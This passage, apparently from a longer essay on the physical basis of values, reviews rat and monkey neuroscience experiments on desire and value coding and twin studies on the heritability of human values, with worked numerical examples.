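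The results do not show that the preference is identical to this pattern of response. Researchers could test that claim, because they can measure the pattern without watching the fly choose. But the pattern often failed to match the preference, and the measurements were too noisy to tell real exceptions from errors. Other proteins or the shapes of the neurons could also affect the preference, so two flies might prefer the same smell for different physical reasons. The experiment also could not show what the surroundings contribute, because every fly chose between the same smells in the same kind of tunnel.

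## The same brain in different bodily states and surroundings

The flies that preferred different smells were different animals in the same kind of tunnel. Other experimenters use the same animal throughout and change either its bodily state or the room it is in. If it then approaches something it used to avoid, its genes and upbringing can't explain the change, because neither has changed.

### A lever that came before salt

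In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats and then changed their bodily state. During training, a thin tube delivered liquid straight into each rat's mouth. Whenever a certain metal lever came out of the wall with a certain sound, the rat got water containing 9 per cent salt, about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The liquid came regardless of what the rat did. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

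After at least 50 pairings of lever and liquid, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a shortage of sodium, a condition the rats had never experienced. The next day, the levers came out without any liquid, so the rats still had only ever found water this salty disgusting. Yet the first time the salt lever appeared, they went to it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day.

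The rats approached the sugar lever no more than before and still ignored the third one, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or fonder of levers. Later that day, the researchers let them taste the salt water again. Signs of pleasure, such as licking the paws, were 40 times as common as on earlier days, and signs of disgust were less than half as common. Tasting the salt water did not make the salt lever any more attractive. After five days with free access to salt, the lever had lost much of its attraction, even though the rats had liked the salt water when they last tasted it.

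Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats had learned that the lever meant a salty taste, and that their brains used the current state of the body to recalculate whether to pursue it. They use the model in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009). Ignoring later rewards, the pull of a cue in this model is *r* + log κ, where *r* is its learned value and κ depends on the state of the body. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2. In a normal rat κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the pull is also −2. If a shortage of sodium raises κ to 150, the pull becomes about −2 + 5 = 3 with no new learning. κ has to be specific to salt, since the shortage did not make the other levers more attractive.

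The change affected only some of the things a rat might do to get salt. In earlier experiments, rats trained to perform an action for salt did not perform it more when they were short of sodium, unless they had already tasted salt while short of it. Robinson and Berridge think a distinctive cue explains the different results. If so, the rats in their experiment began to seek salt in some ways before others, and for a while "they want salt" would have predicted only part of their behaviour.

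### One drug in two rooms

Reynolds and Berridge (2008), in *Emotional environments retune the valence of appetitive versus fearful functions*, changed the room in which they tested rats. They injected tiny drops of the drug DNQX into the nucleus accumbens, a structure near the front of the brain involved in both desire and fear. The drug blocks signals that come largely from the cortex. According to the University of Michigan press release *Changing stress levels can make brain flip from "desire" to "dread"*, a drop at the front of the structure made rats eat more than eight times as much as usual, while a drop at the back made them behave as if they had met a snake or a scorpion.

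The effect of drops in the middle depended on where the rat was. Drops nearly anywhere in the structure produced eating when the rat was in its home room, but drops in most of the structure produced fear when it was in a laboratory with bright lights and loud Iggy Pop music. The 2015 review *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* notes that the same injection at the same site in the same rat could have opposite effects in the two rooms.

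Richard, Plawecki and Berridge (2013), in *Nucleus accumbens GABAergic inhibition generates intense eating and fear*, repeated the experiment with 29 rats in three rooms. The home room was quiet, with dim red light. The standard laboratory was as bright as an office, and the stressful room was about twice as bright, with the album *Raw Power* playing. Each rat received the drug once in each room. On other days it received the same liquid without the drug, so the researchers could subtract the effect of the room alone. They varied the order of the tests from rat to rat. The people who scored the films did not know which injection a rat had received.

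At home, the drug made rats eat without fear at more than 75 per cent of the sites, compared with 31 per cent in the stressful room. Some rats kicked their bedding forwards, as rats do to drive off a predator. This happened at more than 55 per cent of sites in the stressful room and 31 per cent in the standard one, and almost disappeared at home. The rats ate only slightly less in the stressful room than in the standard one, a difference that could have been chance. The light and noise therefore seem to have increased fear more than they reduced appetite.

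Another 30 rats went through the same tests with a different drug, muscimol, which quietens the neurons directly. It also produced eating when injected at the front and fear when injected at the back. The room made almost no difference, except that the rats kicked their bedding less at home, perhaps because they could see little to kick it at in the dark. So whether a stressful room turns appetite into fear depends on what is happening in the brain. Richard and colleagues suggest that information about the surroundings reaches the nucleus accumbens through the signals from the cortex that DNQX disrupts, and that muscimol bypasses them.

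The room also changed how the nucleus accumbens worked. In her dissertation *Mesocorticolimbic Generation of Desire and Dread along a Rostrocaudal Gradient*, Richard (2012) combined DNQX with drugs that block one or both of two types of receptor, D1 and D2, for the chemical messenger dopamine. DNQX could produce eating only if the D1 receptors were working, and fear only if both types were. When a change of room switched a site from eating to fear, the effect of DNQX there went from depending on D1 receptors alone to depending on both types.

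### Whether the wants changed

The salt experiment changed the rats' bodies, and the DNQX experiments changed their surroundings. But in both cases, the rats may have wanted the same things all along and only behaved differently.

One could say that the rats in the salt experiment always wanted the right amount of sodium, and that salt was a means to it, as Ana's umbrella is a means to staying dry. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) models salt appetite in roughly this way, with a drive that measures how far the body is from balance. Suppose the right level of sodium is 100, the drive is the square of the distance from it, and a drink of salt water adds 10. When a rat is at 100, the drink would raise its drive from 0 to 100, so the rat finds it repellent. When the same rat is at 80, the drink would lower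 its drive from 400 to 100, so the same rule makes the drink attractive.

This description covers both days and predicts that the attraction will fade once the rat has enough salt. But the rats did not know that salt would restore their sodium, so it was not a means in the way an umbrella is. They also seemed to enjoy the taste itself. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports a similar reversal in the rats' dopamine neurons. The taste of salt reduced the neurons' activity below its usual level in normal rats, but in rats short of sodium it produced higher peaks than sugar did. If the rats were steering towards the taste, one of their ends changed overnight, whereas if they were steering towards sodium balance, none of their ends changed. Both descriptions are true of the rats in the thin sense of "value", and they differ only in whether "varied circumstances" includes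 varied states of the body.

The results from the two rooms are harder to interpret. A rat that always wants food and safety will do more to protect itself where it expects danger, so the bright, noisy room may have changed only what the rats believed. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to keep the rats' expectations of danger the same, and nobody did. Rats given muscimol heard the same music and saw the same lights without becoming more afraid, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But muscimol's effect may have been so strong that the rats' beliefs no longer mattered. DNQX also may not have made food more enjoyable. In *Desire and Dread from the Nucleus Accumbens*, both drugs made rats eat more, but only muscimol changed their expressions of pleasure and disgust at tastes.

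A shortage of sodium changes a rat's blood and brain, and a loud room changes its brain through its ears, so these results don't show that two agents with the same structure can have different values. They do count against some specific identity claims. One such claim would be that wanting food is the blocking of certain signals at one site in the nucleus accumbens. The rats that became afraid when DNQX blocked those signals in the stressful room are counterexamples. The results also show that we couldn't predict what a rat will pursue today from a map of its wiring alone. We would need to know the hormone levels in its blood and what its neurons were currently doing.

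### Neurons that track the worth of an offer

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area of the brain just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. They found neurons whose activity seemed to follow value directly. Each monkey's choices showed how much one juice was worth to it relative to the other. For example, if a monkey offered one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice chooses each about half the time, a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to it.

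Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis describes three groups of neurons. Neurons in the first group each track the value of one of the juices on offer, those in the second track the value of the juice the monkey chooses, and those in the third respond to which juice it chooses. The table below shows what each group would track for this monkey, with values in drops of apple juice.

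| Offer | Choice | Value of the apple juice offered | Value of the juice chosen | Juice chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 2 apple | Grape | 2 | 3 | Grape |
| 2 grape or 3 apple | Grape | 3 | 6 | Grape |
| 1 grape or 6 apple | Apple | 6 | 6 | Apple |

A neuron that tracks the value of the chosen juice should fire equally in the last two rows, even though the monkey gets two drops of one juice in one row and six drops of a different juice in the other. Many neuroscientists therefore describe these neurons as using a common currency. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) questions whether there is a common currency, but it describes similar evidence from a study of people, in which activity in this part of the brain followed the rate at which they traded money for the sight of attractive faces.

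Economists have usually claimed much less. Milton Friedman compared people making choices to an expert billiards player, who plays as if he knew geometry but need not know any. Paul Glimcher, a founder of neuroeconomics, made a real identity claim. In *Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis* (2011), he defined the subjective value of an option as the average firing rate of particular groups of neurons, measured in impulses per second. Researchers can measure firing with electrodes and preferences from choices, so the claim could turn out to be false and is therefore not empty.

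### When the other options change

The main difficulty for Glimcher's definition is that a neuron's response to an option can depend on what else is available. Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found in 1999 that some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a food when the alternative was better and strongly to the same food when the alternative was worse. But Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, found that neurons' responses to a juice did not depend on which other juice was on offer. The results may differ because Tremblay and Schultz used the same pair of foods for many trials in a row, while Padoa-Schioppa and Assad mixed the pairs. The neurons may adjust to what has been available recently, and not to each new pair.

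Later recordings support this. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, these neurons spread their firing over whatever range of values is currently available. Suppose a neuron can add up to 20 impulses per second. If the monkey's offers range from 0 to 2 drops, an offer of 2 drops adds all 20, but if they range from 0 to 10, the same offer adds only 4. Yet changing the range did not change the monkeys' preferences, so some later stage in the brain must correct for it. If value were simply firing rate, 2 drops would have lost four-fifths of their value without affecting the monkey's choices.

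Glimcher's colleague Kenway Louie found a different kind of dependence in the parietal cortex, an area further back in the brain that helps direct eye movements. In experiments with monkeys, a neuron that responded to one target on a screen fired less when looking at the other targets would earn more juice. Louie and Glimcher explained this by divisive normalization, in which the brain divides the value of each option by the total value of all the options plus a constant. If option *i* is worth *v*ᵢ, the neuron for it fires at

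*R*ᵢ = *K* × *v*ᵢ / (σ + the sum of all the values)

where *K* is the highest possible rate and σ is the constant. Suppose *K* is 100 impulses per second, σ is 10, and options A and B are worth 50 and 40. The bottom line is 10 + 50 + 40 = 100, so the neurons fire at 50 and 40. Now add an option C, worth 25. The bottom line rises to 125 and the rates for A and B fall to 40 and 32.

The firing rate for A is still higher than the rate for B, but by 8 impulses per second instead of 10. Firing is noisy, so a smaller gap leads to more mistakes. If the difference between the two rates varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10, A's rate will be higher than B's 84 per cent of the time without C and 79 per cent with it. An option the animal hardly ever chooses can therefore make the animal worse at choosing between the other two.

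*Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* (Zimmermann, Glimcher and Louie, 2018) extends the model to include past options, which also affected how consistently monkeys chose. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* (2018) reports divisive normalization in the orbitofrontal cortex as well, though its strength depended on the type of choice.

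However, *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023) found that division describes human learning from rewards poorly, and noted little evidence for it in the brain's main valuation areas. A rival rule measures each option's position between the worst and the best available. Under this rule, B scores 0 when only A and B are available, but 0.6 when C is added, because B is then 15 units above C, the new worst option, in a range of 25. The rule therefore predicts that adding C will raise the response to B, rather than lower it as division predicts.

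Either way, someone who accepts Glimcher's definition has to say that A can become less valuable to an animal because C appeared on a screen. The word "value" can be used that way, but this use does not fit the thin sense well, since the animal still prefers A to B and B to C. A better identity claim would equate value with a neuron's firing relative to its current range, or with the firing together with whatever later corrects for that range. Those are still facts about structure, although recent surroundings set the range. But a single neuron's firing rate would then be like the position of a thermostat's switch, which has its usual effect only when the rest of the system is connected correctly.

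### Desires as states of the reward system

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder identified desires with a different physical system. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he noted that a desire usually moves us to act, makes us pleased when we get what we want, and makes getting it work as a reward. He thought that reward was essential to desire, and that action and pleasure were its typical effects. Most philosophers have instead treated action or pleasure as essential.

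Schroeder used "reward" to mean a learning signal in the brain, not a treat. When something turns out better than expected, the brain releases this signal, probably dopamine, which strengthens the connections that were active just before. On Schroeder's theory, Ben wants the Blue Jackets to win for its own sake if his brain's representation of their winning tends to contribute to this signal. Suppose a win counts as 10 and Ben thinks they have a 30 per cent chance of winning. The expected reward is 3, so a win produces a signal of 10 − 3 = 7. If he had been certain they would win, there would be no signal, but he would still want the win because it would still count as 10 in the calculation.

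Schroeder's theory fits the finding that dopamine neurons responded to salt in opposite ways depending on the rat's sodium level. On his view, the shortage of sodium gave the rats a desire for salt by changing what counted as a reward. The theory also has an advantage over "whatever made her do it", because researchers can study how a signal affects learning without first knowing what a person pursues.

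One objection to Schroeder's theory is that a creature might pursue things without being able to learn from rewards. For example, a man's brain connections might stop changing after an injury. When thirsty, he would still look for a drink in one place after another, as Swampman did, so he would want one in the thin sense, and most people would say he wanted one in the ordinary sense too. Schroeder could reply that drinking still contributes to the reward signal even though the man no longer learns from it. But if the signal disappeared and the man kept looking for water, the theory would imply that he had stopped wanting it, which is hard to accept.

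Schroeder's theory also places part of a desire outside the reward system. Ben's desire is about the Blue Jackets only if his brain represents them rather than an indistinguishable team on Twin Earth. If what a representation is about depends on surroundings or history, then so does what Ben wants, even if the reward system explains why he wants it.

### Choosing without calculating values

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally calculates values. They define a value as a single number on a scale that applies to every kind of good, which an option has by itself and not just in comparison with other options. They accept that people can calculate such numbers when they need to. But someone choosing between an orange and a car does not need to, because thirst or the need to get somewhere will determine the choice.

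People also have other ways of choosing. Someone looking for a flat could compare all the rents first and consider size only if the rents were similar. In laboratory studies where people uncover information about the options piece by piece, they tend to look at one feature across all the options instead of adding up everything about one option before turning to the next. Simple rules like these can explain why some people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no fixed set of values allows.

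Hayden and Niv describe how honeybees choose a new home. Possible sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, such as size and exposure to wind. Each scout checks only three or four of them, and not accurately. If a site seems good enough, the scout advertises it, and scouts for different sites compete for supporters until one site has enough. Someone recording the bees would find signals that correlated with the quality of the sites, but no bee would have worked out what any site was worth. Similarly, neurons whose firing correlates with value may not be computing value.

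They give several reasons to think this is true of the orbitofrontal cortex. Attention, arousal and the vigour of movements all tend to rise with the value an animal expects, so a neuron that tracks any of them will appear to track value. Most neurons in the area show no relation to value, and among those that do, some fire more for better options and others fire less. When an experiment has only three or four options, neurons that merely distinguished between them would sometimes fire in order of value by chance. And when monkeys see two offers one after the other, neurons respond to the second according to the difference between the two, which suggests that the comparison has already happened.

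Some evidence fits the value account better than this suggests. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex that respond to a smell preceding a juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. If the neurons only identified the juice, their response should not drop, although it might if they tracked attention.

Hayden and Niv propose stricter tests. One is to show a monkey two new offers of 0.1 ml of juice together and see whether the neurons respond as they do to a single offer of 0.2 ml. This would help rule out neurons that merely recognise familiar options, but not neurons that track volume. A better version might combine different juices whose total value the monkey's choices had already revealed.

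Another test is meant to change what people choose without changing how much they value the options. Experimenters can make people choose a snack more often just by drawing their attention to it. Hayden and Niv regard this as a change in preference but not in value, and point out that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes too. This argument is weaker, because it assumes that the snack's value stayed the same. Hayden and Niv say that there is no independent standard for telling value from preference, and call this "the neuroeconomic relativity problem". The problem mostly disappears in the thin sense of value, in which people value the snack more if they reliably go to more trouble to get it than they did before.

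Their alternative is that the brain learns directly what to do. They describe a standard learning method in which one part, the critic, estimates how good a situation is overall, and another part, the actor, stores tendencies to act. When things turn out better than the critic's estimate, the actor becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. Suppose four actions produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up always taking the third, with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. No other policy yields more juice, but you can't tell from these tendencies that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

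An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues (2015) supports this view. People learned which of two options more often won a reward, and which of two others more often led to a punishment. Suppose the worse rewarding option won £1 a quarter of the time, an average gain of 25p, and the better punishing option lost £1 a quarter of the time, an average loss of 25p. When people chose between options like these, they tended to take the one that loses money. A learner that stores tendencies would do this, because it has learned to choose the better punishing option and avoid the worse rewarding one. But a learner that stores each option's value relative to its alternative would do it too, so the result is stronger evidence against fixed values on a common scale than against values in general.

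If Hayden and Niv are right, Glimcher's identity claim fails for many ordinary choices, because no firing rate represents what an option is worth. Schroeder's theory is less threatened, because the critic still needs some measure of reward to learn from. Agents would also still have values in the thin sense. If an experimenter cut the juice for the third action to 1 drop, the actor would keep taking that action for a while, but it would eventually learn to take the fourth instead. The actor steers towards juice even though no part of it stores how much juice each action brings.

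### Stimulating and silencing the neurons

A correlation between firing and value cannot show that the firing affects choices. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues tested whether it does in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020). They passed electric current into the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices. A weak current shifted the monkeys' choices in a predictable direction, and a strong one made the choices more erratic.

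If the neurons spread their firing over the available range, 2 extra impulses per second should count as 0.2 drops when offers run up to 2 drops, and as a whole drop when they run up to 10. A weak current that excites the neurons for both juices should therefore favour the juice with the wider range, as Ballesta and colleagues found. The direction of this shift is harder to explain if the current only distracted the monkeys. The result does not show that the neurons use a single scale for every kind of good, since the monkeys were choosing only between juices.

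Experiments that silence the area have given conflicting results. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) used light to switch off part of the orbital cortex while mice chose between juices. The mice's choices became more variable, and the relative value of the juices changed erratically. But in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) silenced the middle part of the area in rats, and the rats chose between foods as before. An earlier experiment had found that silencing the outer part did not affect rats' choices either. Silencing the middle part did disrupt the same rats' behaviour in a task where each reward took more work than the last, which shows that the method was working.

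Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, argue that animals do not need the orbitofrontal cortex to choose between things whose value they have already experienced. They describe an emerging view that it represents how a task or an environment is organised, so that the animal can predict what will happen and how valuable it will be. This might explain why silencing the area has an effect in some tasks and not others, although differences between mice and rats, or other differences between the tasks, might also explain it.

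Value may also be spread across several brain areas. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) lists several other regions with neurons that track subjective value, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the thalamus, and interfering with each of them affects decisions. If these regions can partly compensate for one another, silencing one might not change an animal's choices even if it normally contributes to them. An identity claim about value would then have to name a circuit of several regions, and researchers would have to interfere with more than one at a time to test it.

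## Twin studies of human values

Researchers cannot clone people or raise them in identical environments, so they compare identical twins with fraternal ones. Twin studies of values need measurements from hundreds or thousands of people, so they use questionnaires rather than electrodes. Many recent studies use a scheme that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992.

Schwartz describes values as goals that people rank by importance and that apply across many situations. *Basic Values, Career Orientations, and Career Anchors* describes his scheme of ten values. Psychologists usually sort nine of them into four groups, which form two pairs of opposites. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is the opposite of conservation (tradition, conformity and security). Self-transcendence (benevolence, or care for the people one knows, and universalism, or care for everyone) is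 the opposite of self-enhancement (power and achievement). The tenth value, hedonism, shares elements of both openness and self-enhancement.

In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, people read 40 short descriptions of someone and rate from 1 to 6 how much that person is like them. One describes a person who likes taking risks and is always looking for adventures. In *Values in Middle Childhood*, Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015) instead had seven-year-olds sort 20 cartoons. Each child had to choose exactly two as very important and two as not at all important, so no child could rate everything highly.

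Answers like these are closer to values in the demanding sense than in the thin sense, because people are reporting goals they recognise as their own. The addict who hates a drug would probably not rate the pleasure it gives him as important, even though he keeps seeking the drug.

### Dividing up the variation

Identical twins share nearly all their DNA, while fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home, so if identical twins have more similar values than fraternal twins, their greater genetic similarity may be the reason.

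Researchers measure the similarity with a correlation, which is 1 if twins always match and 0 if they are no more alike than strangers. They then divide the variation within a group into three shares that add up to 1. *A* is the genetic share, also called heritability. *C* is the share due to the shared environment, which is whatever makes twins alike apart from their genes. *E* is the share due to the non-shared environment, which is whatever makes identical twins differ. Identical twins have all of *A* and *C* in common, and fraternal twins have half of *A* and all of *C*, so

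identical correlation = *A* + *C*

fraternal correlation = *A*/2 + *C*

Solving these gives

*A* = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)

*C* = 2 × fraternal correlation − identical correlation

*E* = 1 − identical correlation

Suppose the correlation is 0.40 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins. The genetic share is 2 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 40 per cent, the shared environment accounts for 0.40 − 0.40 = 0, and the non-shared environment accounts for the remaining 60 per cent. If the fraternal correlation were 0.30, the genetic share would fall to 20 per cent and the shared environment would account for another 20 per cent.

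"Non-shared environment" is a misleading name for the last share. *Developmental Language Disorder and Psychopathology* includes in it random biological noise during development and measurement error, as well as friends that only one twin has. If people's values stayed the same for a week but their answers at the start and end correlated at only 0.8, 20 of the 60 percentage points would be measurement error. Genes and the non-shared environment would then each account for half of the remaining variation.

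The formulas can also give impossible results. *Phenotypic, Genetic, and Environmental Properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire* (Schermer, Feather and colleagues, 2008) reports correlations for conformity of 0.44 in identical twins and 0.00 in fraternal twins. From these, the formulas give a genetic share of 88 per cent and a shared-environment share of −44 per cent. Chance could produce such figures in a small sample. So could genes that have an effect only in combination, because identical twins share every combination and fraternal twins share few. The study's own model, which did not allow negative shares, put the genetic share at 38 per cent.

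### Estimates for ten values

*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of human values. In most studies and for most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent. That range probably makes genes look more important than they are, since it leaves out estimates too small or too uncertain to reach significance. The shared environment generally had weaker effects, and the non-shared environment contributed to every value.

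One study came very close to the worked example. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, gave questionnaires to 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. On the scale from conservation to openness, the correlation was 0.40 for identical twins, 0.17 for fraternal twins of the same sex and 0.22 for brothers and sisters. The researchers attributed 41 per cent of the variation to genes, 59 per cent to the non-shared environment and none to the shared environment. On the scale from self-transcendence to self-enhancement, the genetic share was 47 per cent.

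The table below compares their estimates for single values with those of Schermer and colleagues, who surveyed 690 Australian twins aged 18 to 33.

| Value | Genetic share in German children (%) | Genetic share in Australian adults (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 47 | 0 |
| Benevolence | 40 | 28 |
| Self-direction | 39 | 15 |
| Conformity | 27 | 38 |
| Stimulation | 23 | 19 |
| Power | 21 | 11 |
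| Hedonism | 12 | 18 |
| Security | 0 | 31 |

Most of these differences could be due to chance. The Australian sample included only 280 complete pairs, so the plausible ranges were wide. For power, the range ran from 0 to 39 per cent, and only the ranges for benevolence, conformity and tradition excluded zero. The gap for achievement is harder to attribute to chance, because the Australian range for it went no higher than 25 per cent. But the two groups differed in country as well as age, so the gap does not show that genes matter less for achievement as people grow up.

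Kandler and colleagues also surveyed 388 of the mothers and 249 of the fathers to test whether children take on their parents' values by living with them. If genes account for 41 per cent of the variation, parents' and children's values should correlate at about 0.2 through genes alone, or 0.25 allowing for couples' tendency to have similar values. On the scale from conservation to openness, the measured correlations were between 0.10 and 0.18 after correction for age and sex. The researchers concluded that parents and children have similar values mainly because they share genes.

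That conclusion assumes that the same genes influence values at both ages. If only half of the genetic influence on a nine-year-old's values still operates in a forty-year-old, genes would produce a correlation of about 0.12, and upbringing could account for some of the rest.

The estimated genetic share can depend as much on the choice of model as on the data. Uzefovsky and colleagues studied 174 pairs of Israeli twins and reported genetic shares of 47 per cent for self-enhancement, 31 per cent for conservation and 29 per cent for self-transcendence. For self-enhancement, the correlations were 0.45 for identical twins and 0.28 for fraternal twins, so the formulas give a genetic share of 34 per cent and a shared environment of 11 per cent. A model without any shared environment fitted the data about as well, so the researchers chose it, which raised the genetic estimate to 47 per cent. But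 with so few pairs, the shared environment could plausibly have accounted for as much as 43 per cent.

In the same study, children from religious families rated conservation 3.35 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.13 for other children. Twins have the same family religion, so any effect it has on both of them should count as shared environment. The estimate of shared environment's contribution to conservation was zero, but the plausible range went up to 32 per cent, easily wide enough to include such an effect.

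Uzefovsky and colleagues argue that religion probably promotes these values, because seven-year-olds do not choose their family's religion. But their parents may have chosen it partly because they value tradition, in which case they could pass on genes for valuing tradition as well as the religion.

### Whether genes matter more with age

Among the seven-year-olds, the estimated genetic influence on openness to change was zero. The non-shared environment accounted for 81 per cent of the variation and the shared environment for 19 per cent. Uzefovsky and colleagues suggest that adults control most of what seven-year-olds do, and that curious children can act on their curiosity only when they have more freedom. *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, by Knafo and Spinath, did find a genetic influence on the scale from conservation to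 openness in 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. The two studies may not disagree, though, because the plausible genetic share for the seven-year-olds ran up to 40 per cent.

Evidence from older twins is mixed. In a study that followed twins from adolescence into young adulthood, the genetic share for religious values rose from 29 to 41 per cent, while the share due to the shared environment fell from 44 to 37 per cent. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, expected a similar rise for two political attitudes, authoritarianism (a preference for security and established conventions) and social dominance orientation (a preference for ranking some groups above others). They compared 1,440 families whose twins were about 15, 21 or 27 years old.

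The genetic share did not change significantly with age for either attitude. For authoritarianism, surroundings that only the twins shared mattered more among the adults than among the adolescents, although one would expect them to matter less after twins leave home.

This study, which measured each attitude with only four questions, also gives some idea of how much of the variation attributed to the non-shared environment is measurement error. After the researchers removed an estimate of the error, the non-shared environment accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in authoritarianism and 37 per cent in social dominance orientation. A short questionnaire can therefore make the non-shared environment look much more important than it is.

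Studies of moral concerns also conflict. Zakharin and Bates (2022) found that two broad moral factors were heritable, using a total sample of 2,020. An earlier study of Australian twins, which they cite, had found no consistent evidence of genetic influence on such concerns. *Basic value orientations and moral foundations* (Zapko-Willmes, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021), a study of 555 pairs, found a substantial genetic overlap between conservation and one group of moral concerns, though each also had its own genetic influences.

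Following people over time can show the effects of their environment more directly. *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (2024) examined why people's political views change. Both genes and environment help to keep views stable, according to a news report on the research by Dolan (2024), *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology*. The researchers attributed changes in views to the environment. If genes drove the changes, identical twins would change in more similar ways than fraternal twins. Only the shared environment mattered for changes in views on social issues, while both the shared and unshared environment mattered for economic views.

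This is better evidence than a single survey could provide that surroundings change adults. But it concerns political opinions, and a person may support a tax only as a means to something else she values. If she stops supporting it because she no longer thinks it helps the poor, she has changed a belief about the tax but may still value helping the poor as much as before.

### Genes that work through surroundings

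Surroundings can be important even when the genetic share is large. Suppose a slight inherited curiosity leads one girl to ask more questions than her classmates. Her teachers give her books, she joins a science club, and at 15 she values self-direction highly. An identical twin would probably have had experiences more like hers than a fraternal twin would. The formulas would therefore include the effects of the books and the club in the genetic share, even if she would have valued self-direction no more than her classmates did without them.

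Bouchard (1990) thought genes might affect psychological differences mostly indirectly, by influencing which experiences people seek out. Identical twins who had grown up apart were about as similar in their social attitudes as those who had grown up together. Indirect influence could explain this, because two girls with the same inherited curiosity can find the same kinds of books even if they grow up in different homes.

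Twins can also influence each other. In *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026) studied the earnings of twins in the United States. One component of earnings is how well a person's employer pays in general. The estimated heritability of that component fell substantially when the researchers left out twins who worked for the same firm. One twin may have helped the other get a job there, in which case the higher estimate would wrongly include the effect of that help as genetic.

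The same could happen with values if identical twins talk more or have more friends in common than fraternal twins do. In the example with correlations of 0.40 and 0.20, suppose that this extra contact added 0.05 to the correlation for identical twins. Without it, their correlation would have been 0.35, and the estimates would have been 30 per cent for the genetic share instead of 40, and 5 per cent for the shared environment instead of 0. Extra contact therefore raises the estimated genetic share by twice as much as it raises the correlation for identical twins.

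Data from other relatives can help detect such errors. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* describes IQ data that gave a heritability of 0.56 from twins alone, but 0.33 under a model that included adopted children and allowed parents to pass on traits culturally. Values need not follow the same pattern, and the bias can go the other way. When parents have similar values, fraternal twins may share more than half of the relevant genes. Their similarity is then closer to that of identical twins, so the formulas underestimate the genetic share.

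### Why one person has no share

Genes and experience both affect values by changing the brain, so the genetic share is not the part of a value in the brain, with the rest in the surroundings. If a burglary makes one of two identical twins value security more, the difference counts as non-shared environment, even though the twins' brains now differ too. These studies examine how past surroundings shaped people, and don't address whether surroundings are part of what their values are.

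The shares also cover only differences between people. In the study by Kandler and colleagues, the parents on average rated benevolence highest and power lowest. The children also rated power lowest, and they put benevolence just behind hedonism. Upbringing might teach nearly everyone to put kindness above power, but an influence that affects all children equally doesn't change the correlations between twins. *Value development during adolescence* followed 520 Jewish and Arab teenagers in Israel, who on average came to value power more and tradition less. If every teenager had changed by the same amount, the genetic and environmental shares would have stayed the same.

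The genetic share can also change without any change in how genes work. Suppose that genes contribute 40 units of variance and the environment contributes 60. If schools and homes become more alike and the environmental variance falls to 30, the genetic share rises from 40 per cent to 40/70, or 57 per cent. The psychologist Wendy Johnson and her co-authors say that if environments were the same for everyone, all differences would be heritable. That is slightly too strong, since clones raised in near-identical tanks still differed from one another.

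Including a wider range of environments lowers the genetic share. Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Well-Being*, point out that twin studies of well-being have measured variation within countries but not differences between national averages. If those differences added 50 units of environmental variance, the genetic share would fall from 40/100 to 40/150, or 27 per cent. Most twin studies of values also take their participants from a single country.

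Rectangles show why a share belongs to a group. The following table gives the areas of four rectangles in square metres.

| | 4 metres wide | 6 metres wide |
|---|---|---|
| 9 metres long | 36 | 54 |
| 11 metres long | 44 | 66 |

On average, the extra width adds 20 square metres and the extra length adds 10. Variance depends on squared differences, so width accounts for about four times as much of the variation as length does, 79 per cent compared with 20 per cent. The other 1 per cent arises because extra length adds more area to a wide rectangle than to a narrow one. If we keep only the two rectangles that are 4 metres wide, length accounts for all of the variation.

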